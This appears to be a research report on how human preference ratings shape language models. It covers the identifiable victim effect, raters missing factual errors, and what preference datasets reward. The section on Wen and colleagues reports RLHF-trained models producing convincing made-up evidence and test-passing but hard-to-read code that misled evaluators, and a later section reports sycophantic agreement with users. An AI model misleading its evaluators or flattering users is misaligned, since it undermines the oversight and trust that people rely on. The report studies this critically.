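The effect could be strong in models even though the evidence for it in people is weak, because models are trained on many charity appeals. *Narrative over Numbers* (Raiyan, 2026) reports ten experiments on 16 language models, run in March and April 2026, with 51,955 usable answers. Most of the experiments adapted the Rokia study. The prompt stated that the model had just earned $5 for completing a survey and could donate any of it to Save the Children. The model then read about either one hungry child or the food shortages, chose a whole number of dollars from zero to five, rated how upsetting and touching the situation was, and briefly explained its choice.

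In the basic experiment, models gave an average of $4.06 to the identified child and $3.79 to the statistical victims, a difference of d = 0.223. Raiyan describes this as about twice the human effect, using Lee and Feeley's average of d = 0.10 across human studies. In dollars, however, the models' gap was much smaller than the one in the first Rokia experiment, which the basic experiment copied. The models gave 27 cents more to the identified child, while people gave $1.66 more.

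The pooled d of 0.223 is also somewhat doubtful, because it is hard to reconcile with the results at each temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Raiyan ran every experiment at two temperatures. In the basic experiment, d is 0.24 at temperature 0 and 0.10 at temperature 0.7, and average donations at both temperatures are lower than the pooled averages.

An average hides most of what happened in any case, because the models differed so much:

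| Model | Identified child | Statistical victims | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | $4.36 | $3.18 | 1.56 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | $4.72 | $3.12 | 1.55 |
| Llama 3 70B, instruction-tuned | $5.00 | $4.01 | 1.38 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $5.00 | $4.13 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3 70B, base | $3.11 | $2.25 | 0.47 |
| Grok 4 | $4.29 | $3.89 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $5.00 | $5.00 | none |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $2.95 | $3.00 | −0.30 |
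| DeepSeek-R1 | $2.80 | $3.10 | −0.43 |
| GPT-5.2 | $3.27 | $3.95 | −0.85 |

A negative d means the model gave more to the statistical victims. The differences for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-R1 were statistically significant, but the difference for Claude Opus 4.6 was not. Some models changed direction with the temperature. GPT-OSS-120B slightly favoured the statistical victims at temperature 0 (d = −0.39) but strongly favoured the child at 0.7 (d = 2.64). GPT-5.2 shifted the other way, from 0.44 to −1.57. Given these reversals, it is hard to call either model's result a stable preference.

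The wording of the appeal also mattered. In a later experiment, Raiyan compared named children from the United States, Moldova and Mali with statistics about the same places, and the effect was far larger, between d = 0.99 and 1.26. Another experiment gradually added details about one child. Giving her age raised donations by 38 cents, but adding her sex, name and home town lowered them to $3.27. A full story raised them to $3.62. So a name alone was not enough to raise the models' donations, although the full story may also have made the child's need seem greater.

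Unlike Kogut and Ritov's students, Raiyan's models did not favor a single identified child over an identified group. With full stories, they gave $3.60 to one sick child and $3.59 to a group of eight. Identifying the children raised donations in both cases.

### Reasoning step by step

In people, careful thought seemed to weaken the effect. Raiyan tested whether the same happens in models by adding different instructions to reason before answering:

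| Instruction | Identified child | Statistical victims | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.00 | $2.83 | 0.15 |
| Think step by step | $3.26 | $2.84 | 0.41 |
| Think about how the victims feel | $3.51 | $3.22 | 0.28 |
| Think about lives saved per dollar | $3.15 | $3.23 | −0.05 |

The step-by-step instruction raised the effect from 0.15 to 0.41, even though it told models to consider how many people they could help and how to use the money most effectively. Only the instruction to think about lives saved per dollar removed the effect.

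Raiyan suggests that a model reasoning step by step writes one sympathetic sentence after another, each making the next more likely, but did not check this against the reasoning that the models wrote. Part of the rise in d comes from answers that barely varied. The instruction-tuned Llama 3 70B gave the child $5 almost every time when it reasoned step by step, which left so little variation that its d reached 6.37. But the average gap in dollars also grew, from 17 cents to 42, so low variation does not explain the whole rise.

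More broadly, these donations may not be signs of sympathy. In nine of the ten experiments, including this one, the prompt told the model that it was taking part in a behavioural economics study and should answer as a person would, so the models could have been predicting what a person would give. When Raiyan asked about the identifiable victim effect directly, 94.5 per cent of the answers described it correctly. Rokia comes from a famous paper, so a model might also reproduce that paper's result.

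If the models were imitating participants, they did it imperfectly. When Small and colleagues taught people about the effect, people gave less to Rokia and about the same to the statistical victims. When Raiyan gave models the same lesson, their donations to the identified child didn't change and those to the statistical victims fell by 18 cents, though Raiyan describes this as a close match to the human pattern. Models still favoured the child when they could split $5 between Rokia and a general fund, giving her $2.47 and the fund $1.28, and keeping the rest.

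Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, changed the details of published scenarios to try to keep models from recognizing them. The study tested a related bias, the tendency to see victims as more moral than other people. Five models rated the character of Lucia, a student who lends a classmate her iPad. In one version, the classmate breaks it. Being a victim raised Lucia's rating by 0.5 to 1.9 points on a nine-point scale, compared with about 0.5 in an earlier study of people. Each figure is based on about ten answers per model, so the differences between models mean little, but the rating rose in all five. No model had to choose between one victim and many.

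### Before and after instruction tuning

The most relevant evidence on how raters' votes affect a model comes from comparing two versions of Meta's Llama 3 70B. The base version has only learned to predict text, while the instruction-tuned version has been further trained to answer requests, including with training on preferences. The identifiable victim effect was d = 0.47 in the base version and 1.38 in the tuned one. Raiyan takes this as support for the idea that preference training amplifies the effect, because raters reward answers that sound empathetic.

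The increase is much smaller in dollars. The base version gave the child 86 cents more than the statistical victims, and the tuned version gave her 99 cents more. Yet d nearly tripled, because it measures the gap in standard deviations and the standard deviation shrank. Dividing each gap by its d gives a standard deviation of about $1.83 for the base version and $0.72 for the tuned one. If the tuned version's answers had varied as much as the base version's, d would have been only about 0.54. They varied less partly because the tuned version always gave the child the full $5.

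At temperature 0.7, where Raiyan gives separate results for both versions, the gap between donations to the child and to the statistical victims was 75 cents before tuning and 80 cents after. Tuning mainly made the model more generous to everyone. Averaged over both temperatures, donations rose by $1.89 for the child and $1.76 for the statistical victims.

The $5 ceiling could also have hidden a real increase in the gap. A model that would have given the child $7 can only give her $5, so the true gap after tuning may be wider than 99 cents. The experiment can't distinguish a model that became more partial to the child from one that became more generous overall and reached the limit. A $100 budget would have made it easier to tell the two apart.

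Even if the gap did widen, preference training might not be the cause, because instruction tuning usually includes other steps, such as training the model to imitate answers that people wrote. Raiyan acknowledges that the base and tuned versions can differ in their training data and objectives, and treats the comparison as only suggestive. A better test would compare copies of one model saved just before and just after preference training. Results from the smaller Llama 3 8B don't help, because its tuned version gave $5 to everyone and its base version often failed to answer in the required format.

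Raiyan's other evidence for amplification is weaker. GPT-OSS-120B showed a much larger effect than GPT-OSS-20B, but the models differ in size, and the larger model's effect changed direction with the temperature. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 gave slightly or considerably more to the statistical victims despite extensive training after the base stage, which suggests that preference training doesn't always strengthen sympathy for single victims. The result may depend on what each developer rewards. Raters who follow guidelines about even-handed, careful answers could push a model towards the statistics, while raters who mostly reward warmth could push it towards the child. Raiyan's study contains no raters' votes, so it can't test either possibility.

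### Being moved by a victim and writing about one

All these experiments described a victim to the model and measured its response. The worry about preference training is that a model will put victims into its own answers, which is a different behaviour. A model that gives Rokia all $5 could still answer a question about famine with a table of figures, and one that splits its money evenly could open every answer about hunger with a story about a child because it had learned that readers like such openings.

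Recognising the identifiable victim effect in a text is a separate ability. For *BAIT* (Fettach and De Bie, 2026), trained annotators marked passages in 50 news articles that could trigger any of nine biases in a reader. They found the identifiable victim effect in seven articles. Six leading models came close to human agreement on which kinds of trigger an article contained, but they were poor at finding the passages. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the best model scored 0.22 at finding them, compared with 0.50 for agreement between the two annotators. These scores cover all nine biases combined. They suggest that an AI judge asked to penalise emotional manipulation might notice it in an answer without being able to say where it is.

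The news articles also show that journalists build stories around single victims, and a model trained on their work could learn to do the same before any preference training. To find out whether preference training strengthens the habit, researchers would have to ask a model open questions about famines, diseases and accidents before and after that training, and count how many answers describe one person. They would also need to check whether that person exists, because a model can invent a victim, whereas Rokia came from Save the Children's website.

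## Whether raters notice factual errors

A rater who values accuracy can still choose a false answer because they didn't notice the error. The Bradley-Terry formula can roughly show how much this could matter.

Suppose a vivid but false answer competes with a dull but true one and, using illustrative numbers rather than estimates from data, the error lowers the false answer's reward by 1.0 points while its vividness raises it by 0.4. Raters who notice the error score the false answer 0.6 points behind and pick it 35 per cent of the time, while those who miss the error score it 0.4 points ahead and pick it 60 per cent of the time. If 30 per cent of raters notice the error, the false answer wins about 53 per cent of the votes, even though every rater gives accuracy 2.5 times as much weight as vividness.

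A reward model trained on these votes would score the false answer about 0.1 points higher than the true one. In effect, it would learn a penalty of 0.3 points for the error instead of 1.0, and more votes from similar raters wouldn't correct this. Persuading raters to care more about accuracy wouldn't help much either. If the penalty rose to 2.0 points, the false answer would still get 47 per cent of the votes. If the penalty stayed at 1.0 but 60 per cent of raters noticed the error, it would get 45 per cent. At that penalty, the false answer keeps its majority until about 40 per cent of raters notice the error.

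The example also assumes that raters are equally likely to notice an error however the answer is written. That is probably too optimistic, because some styles seem to make errors harder to spot.

### Assertive answers and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone hides errors. They had five models summarise news articles, describe products and answer how-to questions, and used a hidden instruction to vary the style. They instructed the models either to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", as if they knew the topic very well, or to sound cautious, defensive and uncertain. They also tested simple language, complex language and a baseline with no style instruction.

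This produced 1,500 answers. One group of crowdworkers marked errors in the answers, a second rated overall quality, and a third rated assertiveness and complexity. The third group's ratings confirmed that the instructions had worked. Hosking and colleagues then carefully checked 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table shows the share of answers with a factual error and the share that misrepresented something in the request, for example by changing what an article reported when summarizing it. It excludes answers in which the model refused to respond.

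| Style | Factual errors, crowd | Factual errors, experts | Misrepresented request, crowd | Misrepresented request, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Unassertive | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 16.7% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 10.2% |

The assertive answers contained about twice as many factual errors as the unassertive ones, yet the crowdworkers reported less than a third as many. Complex language had no comparable effect on the factual errors they reported.

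The crowdworkers marked slightly more formatting errors than the experts in most styles, and came close to the experts on whether assertive and unassertive answers were relevant. They may have missed the other errors because finding them requires looking up a fact, or rereading the request to see whether the answer has changed it. But they also missed repetition, which is visible without looking anything up. In assertive answers they reported it 1.2 per cent of the time, against 10.5 per cent for the experts.

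The true error rates are rough estimates, because the experts labeled only about 60 answers in each style and were researchers who knew what they were testing. The crowd's figures use the most common label among several raters, so they can leave out an error that only one rater caught. Individual raters may therefore have noticed more errors than the table shows.

An earlier experiment by Hosking and colleagues suggests that inattention isn't the only reason raters miss factual errors. In some pairs, one answer responded to a different request. Raters scored that answer lower more than 97 per cent of the time, so nearly all of them were paying attention. But they also marked it as less factual, although its facts were no worse than usual. Their general impression of the answer seems to have affected how they judged its facts. If so, raters could also overrate the accuracy of an answer that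 makes a good impression.

The boat story might benefit from this because Ines's grandfather states his theory of the sky without hedging. However, vivid stories are not always more assertive than dry lists, and Hosking and colleagues did not vary how vivid the answers were.

### Wrong answers before and after RLHF

The raters in that experiment had little to gain from finding an error. By contrast, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, paid people more for correct judgments and gave them the means to check. Their study covered two tasks and took about 150 hours of human work.

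In the reading task, 35 freelancers judged answers to questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Each question had one right and one wrong option, and the model picked one and argued for it. The freelancers had three minutes and could consult the passage. They earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it and write tests.

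Wen and colleagues compared each model before and after RLHF. For the reading task, they tried one reward model trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and another trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, which resembled the checks the students tended to run.

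| Task | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

These figures cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The models became barely more accurate overall, if at all, but evaluators approved their answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often. This was not because the evaluators spent less time checking. They used the full three minutes for both versions in the reading task and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model. According to Wen and colleagues, the trained reading models produced more consistent arguments and more convincing made-up evidence, while the trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the students'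 tests.

The increases after training are doubtful evidence about ordinary RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reading models were given only the start of each passage during training. In 86 to 88 per cent of cases, that was too little to work out the answer. The reward models were given none of the passage, so they could reward arguments that sounded right but could not check them against the text.

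Chandna and colleagues corrected these problems and repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward model, using the newer Llama 3.1 instead of Llama 2. The model's accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas it had stayed at about 50 in the original experiment. Wen and colleagues defended the missing information as realistic, because human evaluators often can't read everything. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation or retrain the programming model, for which the code had cut off about a third of the prompts.

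This criticism applies less to the figures from before RLHF, which are more relevant to whether raters notice errors. The freelancers had the passages, although the reward models didn't, and they still approved 41 to 47 per cent of the wrong answers, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

### Newer models and better tools

The models in both studies are old, and errors in newer models' answers may be subtler. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) collected 541 chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. Medical professionals, students training for medical jobs and AI researchers rated each answer as a whole, then checked it section by section for errors. GPT-5 searched for errors they had missed. Medical experts and fact-checkers, both recruited online, then ruled on the disputed sections.

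An individual rater caught only about 20 per cent of the errors that the experts or fact-checkers confirmed, and none of the three groups of raters did well. Many of the errors weren't trivial: the medical experts reported a major error in 35 per cent of their first judgments of disputed sections. If 20 per cent of raters noticed the error in the opening example, instead of 30 per cent, the false answer would win 55 per cent of the votes.

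GPT-5 found far more, between 71 and 80 per cent of the confirmed errors. These figures overstate its performance, though, because its own suggestions partly determined which sections the experts and fact-checkers reviewed.

The ratings of whole answers, which are the closest to a preference vote, were only loosely related to the number of faulty sections (a correlation of −0.39). When an answer had one or two sections and every section contained an error, raters most often judged the whole answer fully accurate.

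The figure of 20 per cent may be too low. The experts and fact-checkers read the comments from the raters and GPT-5, which could have persuaded them of errors that weren't there. They also sometimes counted missing information and bad citations, which the first raters' instructions mostly excluded. When two fact-checkers judged the same section, they agreed only 67 per cent of the time. But even if the true figure were twice as high, it would only reach the 40 per cent at which the false answer in the example stops winning.

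Annotators can also miss errors in summaries. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) describes a second review of 500 summaries that earlier annotators had labelled consistent with their source texts. A language model suggested possible errors for people to check, and the researchers found inconsistencies in 128 of the summaries.

Raters do better when they can research one claim at a time. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked online workers to check 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. Individual raters using web searches judged 75.1 per cent correctly. Taking the majority vote on each sentence raised this to 80.6 per cent, and in a later round, individual raters with more practice reached 82.7 per cent. These figures include true sentences that raters rightly accepted,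 so they don't show what share of the errors raters caught.

Jain and colleagues also built an AI assistant that searched the web and judged each sentence. On its own, it was right 87.7 per cent of the time. They tested different ways of showing its work to raters, focusing on the 280 sentences where it was least confident. The assistant was right on only about 60 per cent of these. Raters judged 69.3 per cent of them correctly without help, and 73.3 per cent when they saw the assistant's search results and quotations from web pages.

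Also showing raters the assistant's reasoning and verdict made them much more accurate when the assistant was right but significantly less accurate when it was wrong, so they gained little overall. In the later round, the web evidence no longer helped the practised raters, and the full output, with verdict and confidence score, made them less accurate than they were with no help. An AI assistant can therefore lead raters to miss errors, much as an assertive answer can.

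### Time, pay, instructions and expertise

Checking facts takes far longer than raters usually spend on a vote. Raters in the Google DeepMind study judged about 25 sentences an hour in their first round. At that rate, checking two answers of ten sentences each would take 48 minutes. Hosking and colleagues paid 60 pence for marking the errors in a pair of answers, and median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical rater must have spent less than three minutes on each pair. They paid 30 pence a pair for overall quality scores, which implies less than a minute and a half.

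Jain and colleagues found that raters improved with practice, but extra time may also explain part of that improvement. In the later round, raters judged only about 13 sentences an hour, although that average includes people who also had the assistant's output to read.

The effect of higher pay is less clear. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) describes a project that spent almost £800 on crowdworkers to evaluate texts based on long inputs. The researchers screened the workers, ran several pilots and offered a bonus for passing an attention check designed to be easy, but only 24 per cent passed. The freelancers in the reading experiment could double their pay by being right, but still approved many wrong answers. However, none of these studies varied pay on its own, and a bonus for each fact checked might work better than one for a correct overall judgment.

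Published instructions to raters vary. For InstructGPT's final evaluation, Ouyang and colleagues told raters that truthfulness usually comes before helpfulness. This rule helps raters decide how much an error should count, but only once they have found it.

Hosking and colleagues told the people marking errors to "use Wikipedia or Google" to check facts. They told the people scoring overall quality to use whatever criteria they thought important and to imagine how happy they would be with each answer as a user. The error markers also gave overall scores, which were more closely related to the errors than the scores from people who hadn't seen the list of error types. So asking raters to look for errors before they vote may give accuracy more influence, at least for the errors they find.

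Instructions can also rule out some checks. Cecil and Freedman told their first raters that verifying references was not part of the task, but let them mark a reference they already knew to be false. A made-up journal article could therefore go unmarked even if every rater followed the instructions.

Raters' beliefs about a model may also affect whether they notice its errors. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) found in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* that changing people's beliefs about an AI agent's abilities could shift their preferences. A rater who thinks a model is an expert might check its facts less, but the study did not test factual accuracy.

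Even medical professionals missed most of the confirmed errors in the medical answers. Untrained raters may also be too easily pleased by a sympathetic tone. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) reports that crowdworkers agreed poorly with experts about how empathic messages were (a median of 0.33 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) and tended to give higher scores than the experts did. However, they were rating empathy, not accuracy.

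Raters also report errors that aren't there. For *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), researchers reviewed 108 passages that crowdworkers had marked for problems such as factual errors. They judged only 45.3 per cent of the marks correct, even though the crowdworkers had passed a qualification task. Like missed errors, these false alarms can lead raters to prefer a false answer to a true one.

### Ratings that change

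Time and instructions can help only if a rating reflects a stable judgment. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many ratings do not. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions they have no opinion about, and often make up a preference on the spot from whatever they happen to notice.

PRISM, one of two datasets that Ghafouri and colleagues examined, contains people's scores out of 100 for models' answers. They looked at 683 pairs of very similar exchanges, each pair scored by the same person, and in about 20 per cent of pairs the two scores differed by at least 15 points. In 44 cases the exchanges were identical. One rater scored the same polite reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues concluded that raters had no real preference in 25 of the 44 cases and had constructed one on the spot in another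 14.

In the other dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful requests to an AI model were. When two requests had the same meaning but different wording, 16.7 per cent of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

The less consistent raters also rated requests as less harmful, by 13.2 points on average. Part of this difference may come from the scale, because someone who rates most requests close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of requests. The choice of raters can therefore matter a great deal, but this result doesn't show that the new labels are better. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing these raters would improve a reward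 model.

These were ratings of harm, not accuracy. Judgments of fact may be more stable, since a rater can look up why the sky is blue but not how harmful a request is. Random inconsistency would move votes towards an even split, which wouldn't favour vivid answers but would weaken the penalty for errors. If the raters who notice the error in the opening example voted at random a quarter of the time, they would pick the false answer 39 per cent of the time instead of 35. The greater risk is that raters who neither know nor check the facts will choose based on whatever stands out, which in a comparison of two explanations of the sky could easily be the fishing boat.

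## What raters reward in preference datasets

The most direct way to tell whether raters prefer stories to facts is to look at how they voted. Several groups have published large collections of votes, and researchers mostly use one of two methods to work out what the raters preferred.

One method adds features of the writing to the Bradley-Terry formula. Chatbot Arena, for example, gives each model a score and fits the scores to its users' votes. A model could score well partly because it writes long, neatly formatted answers. To separate style from everything else, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, gave style its own term:

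P(A preferred to B) = s(m_A − m_B + g × z)

Here m_A and m_B are the two models' scores, z is the difference between the answers in some feature, such as length, and g is the weight of that feature. Li and colleagues divide the difference in length by the combined length of both answers, so 20 extra tokens give z = 0.33 when the answers have 20 and 40 tokens, but only z = 0.02 when they have 500 and 520. If g is large, the feature helps predict votes even after the formula accounts for which models wrote the answers.

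The other method is to label which answer in each pair shows more of a trait, such as friendliness. An AI model usually does the labelling. If voters choose the friendlier answer more than half the time, they favour friendliness or something that tends to accompany it. This method works for traits that a program can't count, but the results depend on the labeller's judgment.

### Length, formatting and cheerfulness

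When Li and colleagues applied the first method in 2024, length had a far larger weight than headers, lists or bold text. After they accounted for all four features, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues added emojis and tone to the formula. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort the chatbot's side of each conversation into one of five tones, then fitted the weights with and without length and formatting.

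| Feature | Weight, with length and formatting included | Weight, without them |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.238 | |
| Headers | 0.029 | |
| Lists | 0.020 | |
| Bold text | 0.014 | |
| Emojis | −0.004 | −0.005 |
| Very positive tone | 0.029 | 0.042 |
| Positive tone | 0.015 | 0.026 |
| Neutral tone | −0.026 | −0.046 |
| Negative tone | −0.043 | −0.052 |
| Very negative tone | −0.003 | 0.001 |

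A very positive tone helped, but it had only about an eighth as much weight as length. Some of its apparent appeal came from length and formatting, because its weight fell from 0.042 to 0.029 once the formula included them.

Chen, Chiang and colleagues also counted how often an answer in one tone beat an answer in another. Each row of this table shows the percentage of wins for the tone on the left:

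| | Against very negative | Against negative | Against neutral | Against positive | Against very positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very negative | | 65 | 54 | 40 | 43 |
| Negative | 35 | | 36 | 29 | 22 |
| Neutral | 46 | 64 | | 41 | 36 |
| Positive | 60 | 71 | 59 | | 45 |
| Very positive | 57 | 78 | 64 | 55 | |

Chen, Chiang and colleagues conclude that voters generally prefer emotional expression to a dry, factual tone, but the table better fits a preference for positive tone. A negative tone is more emotional than a neutral one, yet it lost to neutral 64 per cent of the time. The exception is a very negative tone, which narrowly beat neutral. They suggest that this comes from users who ask the chatbot to make fun of them and enjoy it when it does.

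Even the preference for cheerfulness is probably weaker than the table suggests. Newer models seemed more expressive than older ones, so cheerful answers may have come from better models more often, and the win rates don't adjust for this. The weights, which adjust for the model that wrote each answer, are small.

Tone is also different from emotional content. Gemini was instructed to ignore how happy or sad the subject was and judge only the chatbot's manner. "Negative" meant dismissive, critical or frustrated, not sad. A heartbreaking story about a hungry girl, told kindly, could have counted as positive or neutral, so these results don't show whether voters like such stories.

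### Forty traits in three datasets

The broadest use of the second method is by Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare pairs of answers on 40 traits and either pick the answer that showed more of each trait or record that the trait didn't apply. They then compared these labels with people's votes, using a measure they call strength:

strength = κ × relevance

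On Chatbot Arena, Gemini judged one answer more factually correct than the other in 30 per cent of pairs, and voters chose that answer in about 68 per cent of those. The 30 per cent is the trait's relevance, meaning the share of pairs in which the labeller picked one answer. Cohen's kappa (κ) measures how far the votes agree with the labels beyond chance. Here κ is twice the rate of agreement minus one, so it is 0 if voters choose the answer with the trait half the time and 1 if they always do. For factual correctness κ is 0.35, and multiplying it by relevance gives a strength of about 0.11.

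Findeis and colleagues analysed three datasets. The first was a sample of 10,000 English conversations from Chatbot Arena, collected in summer 2024. The second, MultiPref, has 10,000 comparisons, each with votes from two experts and two non-experts. The third, PRISM, has about 8,000 conversations, mostly about values and controversial topics.

| Trait | Strength, Chatbot Arena | Strength, MultiPref | Strength, PRISM |
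|---|---|---|---|
| More structured formatting | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| More verbose | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| More factually correct | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| More examples | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| More confident | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| More creative and original | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| More empathetic to the user | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Expresses more emotion | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Admits limitations or uncertainty more | −0.05 | 0.01 | −0.01 |

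Emotion has almost no strength in any of the datasets, which counts against the idea that raters generally reward it. But a trait can have a low strength because voters don't care about it or because answers rarely differ in it, and Gemini saw a difference in emotion in only 10 to 15 per cent of pairs. Converting κ back into percentages shows how often voters chose the answer with more of a trait when Gemini did see a difference:

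| Trait | Chatbot Arena | MultiPref | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| More factually correct | 68% | 76% | 76% |
| More creative and original | 65% | 77% | 69% |
| More examples | 62% | 75% | 70% |
| More structured formatting | 62% | 75% | 73% |
| Expresses more emotion | 58% | 72% | 50% |

Correctness ranks first in two of the datasets and roughly ties with creativity in MultiPref. Emotion had no effect in PRISM, where people often discussed subjects such as abortion and religion, and a fairly large effect in MultiPref. So the appeal of emotion seems to depend on the topic and the raters.

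These percentages can't show how much accuracy raters would give up for vividness, because they don't separate out the pairs in which the two conflict. In the data as a whole, answers with one good trait tend to have others. On Chatbot Arena, the answers that Gemini labelled more correct also tended to be longer, more confident and better formatted, and to contain more examples.

The labels for correctness are also unreliable. Two of the researchers labelled 101 comparisons by hand for ten of the traits. When both they and Gemini saw a difference in correctness, Gemini picked the same answer as they did only 64 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for verbosity. The two researchers agreed with each other on correctness 90 per cent of the time.

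If Gemini's errors were random, even voters who always chose the more correct answer would match its labels only 64 per cent of the time. Actual voters matched them 68 per cent of the time. The check was small, so the difference could be chance, but Gemini and the voters may also have made some of the same errors, such as mistaking a long, confident answer for a correct one. In that case, the voters' apparent preference for correct answers is partly a preference for answers that look correct.

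Gemini may have overlooked differences in emotion when it labeled the preference datasets. Findeis and colleagues did not check its emotion labels against human judgments, but in another experiment they compared Gemini's labels with those of Claude Haiku 4.5. Both models judged whether answers by Gemini 2.5 Pro expressed more emotion than answers by GPT-4o. The strength was 0.05 according to Gemini's labels and 0.39 according to Claude's.

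Experts and non-experts had similar preferences in MultiPref, but experts favored length less. The strength of the preference for length was 0.30 and 0.32 in two samples of expert votes, 0.37 in both samples of non-expert votes, and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo, which also judged every pair. Emotion and correctness were not among the five traits on which these groups differed most, so the groups' preference strengths for each of those two traits differed by at most about 0.06. Hiring experts might make votes slightly less sensitive to length, but there is little sign that it would change how much raters reward emotion.

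The main limitation for this report's question is that none of the 40 traits is storytelling or the use of invented cases. The closest is "provides more examples", but an example can be a worked sum or a list of cities. Findeis and colleagues also point out that the results are correlations, so voters may not have cared about the traits themselves.

### Anecdotes on Reddit

When researchers list traits in advance, they can leave out the one that matters. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) instead used a small neural network to find 32 recurring differences between paired answers in each of seven datasets. They had GPT-5 describe each difference in words, then estimated how much each one changed an answer's chance of being preferred, holding length constant.

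In the Reddit data, answers that offered anecdotes or encouragement instead of practical guidance won 10 percentage points more often. This difference occurred in 18 per cent of pairs and is the most direct evidence that voters prefer stories to useful information.

This result does not show that raters prefer stories to facts. The description combines anecdotes with encouragement, so readers may have voted for the encouragement. The votes also came from Reddit users judging comments written by people, not from raters judging a model's answers. A Reddit user who describes their own divorce is offering relevant experience, which a model writing the same comment would not have.

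Movva and colleagues also removed questions with an objectively correct answer, because correctness might dominate the votes on them. The 10-point advantage therefore applies only to questions without such an answer, such as how to handle a difficult sister.

Raters in other datasets had different preferences. In Community Alignment, where raters talked with a model about values, answers that gave practical steps won 17 points more often than answers that gave abstract advice about mindset. Optimistic answers that left out criticism won 12 points more often. Reddit users liked jokes and informal language, while raters in PRISM and in HH-RLHF, an early dataset from Anthropic, disliked them. A developer who mixes several datasets may therefore be training a reward model on conflicting preferences about tone.

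AI judges may favor emotional framing more than people do. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) used a similar method to compare the two. People preferred answers that framed a situation in terms of emotions, empathy or spirituality over answers that framed it in terms of growth, challenge and resilience. AI judges did too, by a margin at least seven percentage points larger. Replacing human votes with AI votes might therefore not reduce the reward for emotion, although this is only one feature and both kinds of framing sound fairly warm.

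### Substance and flattery

An answer can also please a rater by agreeing with them. For *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues had an AI model label about 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF for a range of features, then used the labels to predict which answer raters preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors, though raters also favored truthful answers, other things being equal. The answers came from models that are now very old.

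Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* (2026) provides more recent evidence. Participants talked with two anonymous models about whatever they liked and chose a winner. By June 2026, the project had collected 50,769 votes for one model or the other from 23,707 people in Britain and the United States. Prolific sells AI developers and other customers access to human participants, so it has an interest in showing that human votes are worth paying for.

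Prolific had a language model score each conversation for qualities such as how well the answers achieved the user's goal, how much they flattered the user and how long they were. The main finding was that wins by a more effective answer that was neither longer nor more flattering were 2.49 times as common as wins by a less effective answer that was longer or more flattering.

The ratio leaves out many votes, such as those where the better answer was also longer. Prolific's figures imply that the two kinds of win it compares make up only about a quarter of the total. A language model scored effectiveness by how well an answer met the user's goal, so an answer with a confident mistake might have scored well. The finding is good evidence that people don't simply vote for flattery or length, but weaker evidence that they vote for accurate answers.

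Prolific also estimated how much a lead of one standard deviation on each quality helped an answer. The percentages below convert its odds ratios into the chance of winning an otherwise even contest.

| Quality | Chance of winning, all votes pooled | Chance of winning, accounting for the models' overall strength |
|---|---|---|
| Achieving the user's goal | 60% | 56% |
| Flattery | 57% | 53% |
| Length | 48% | 49% |

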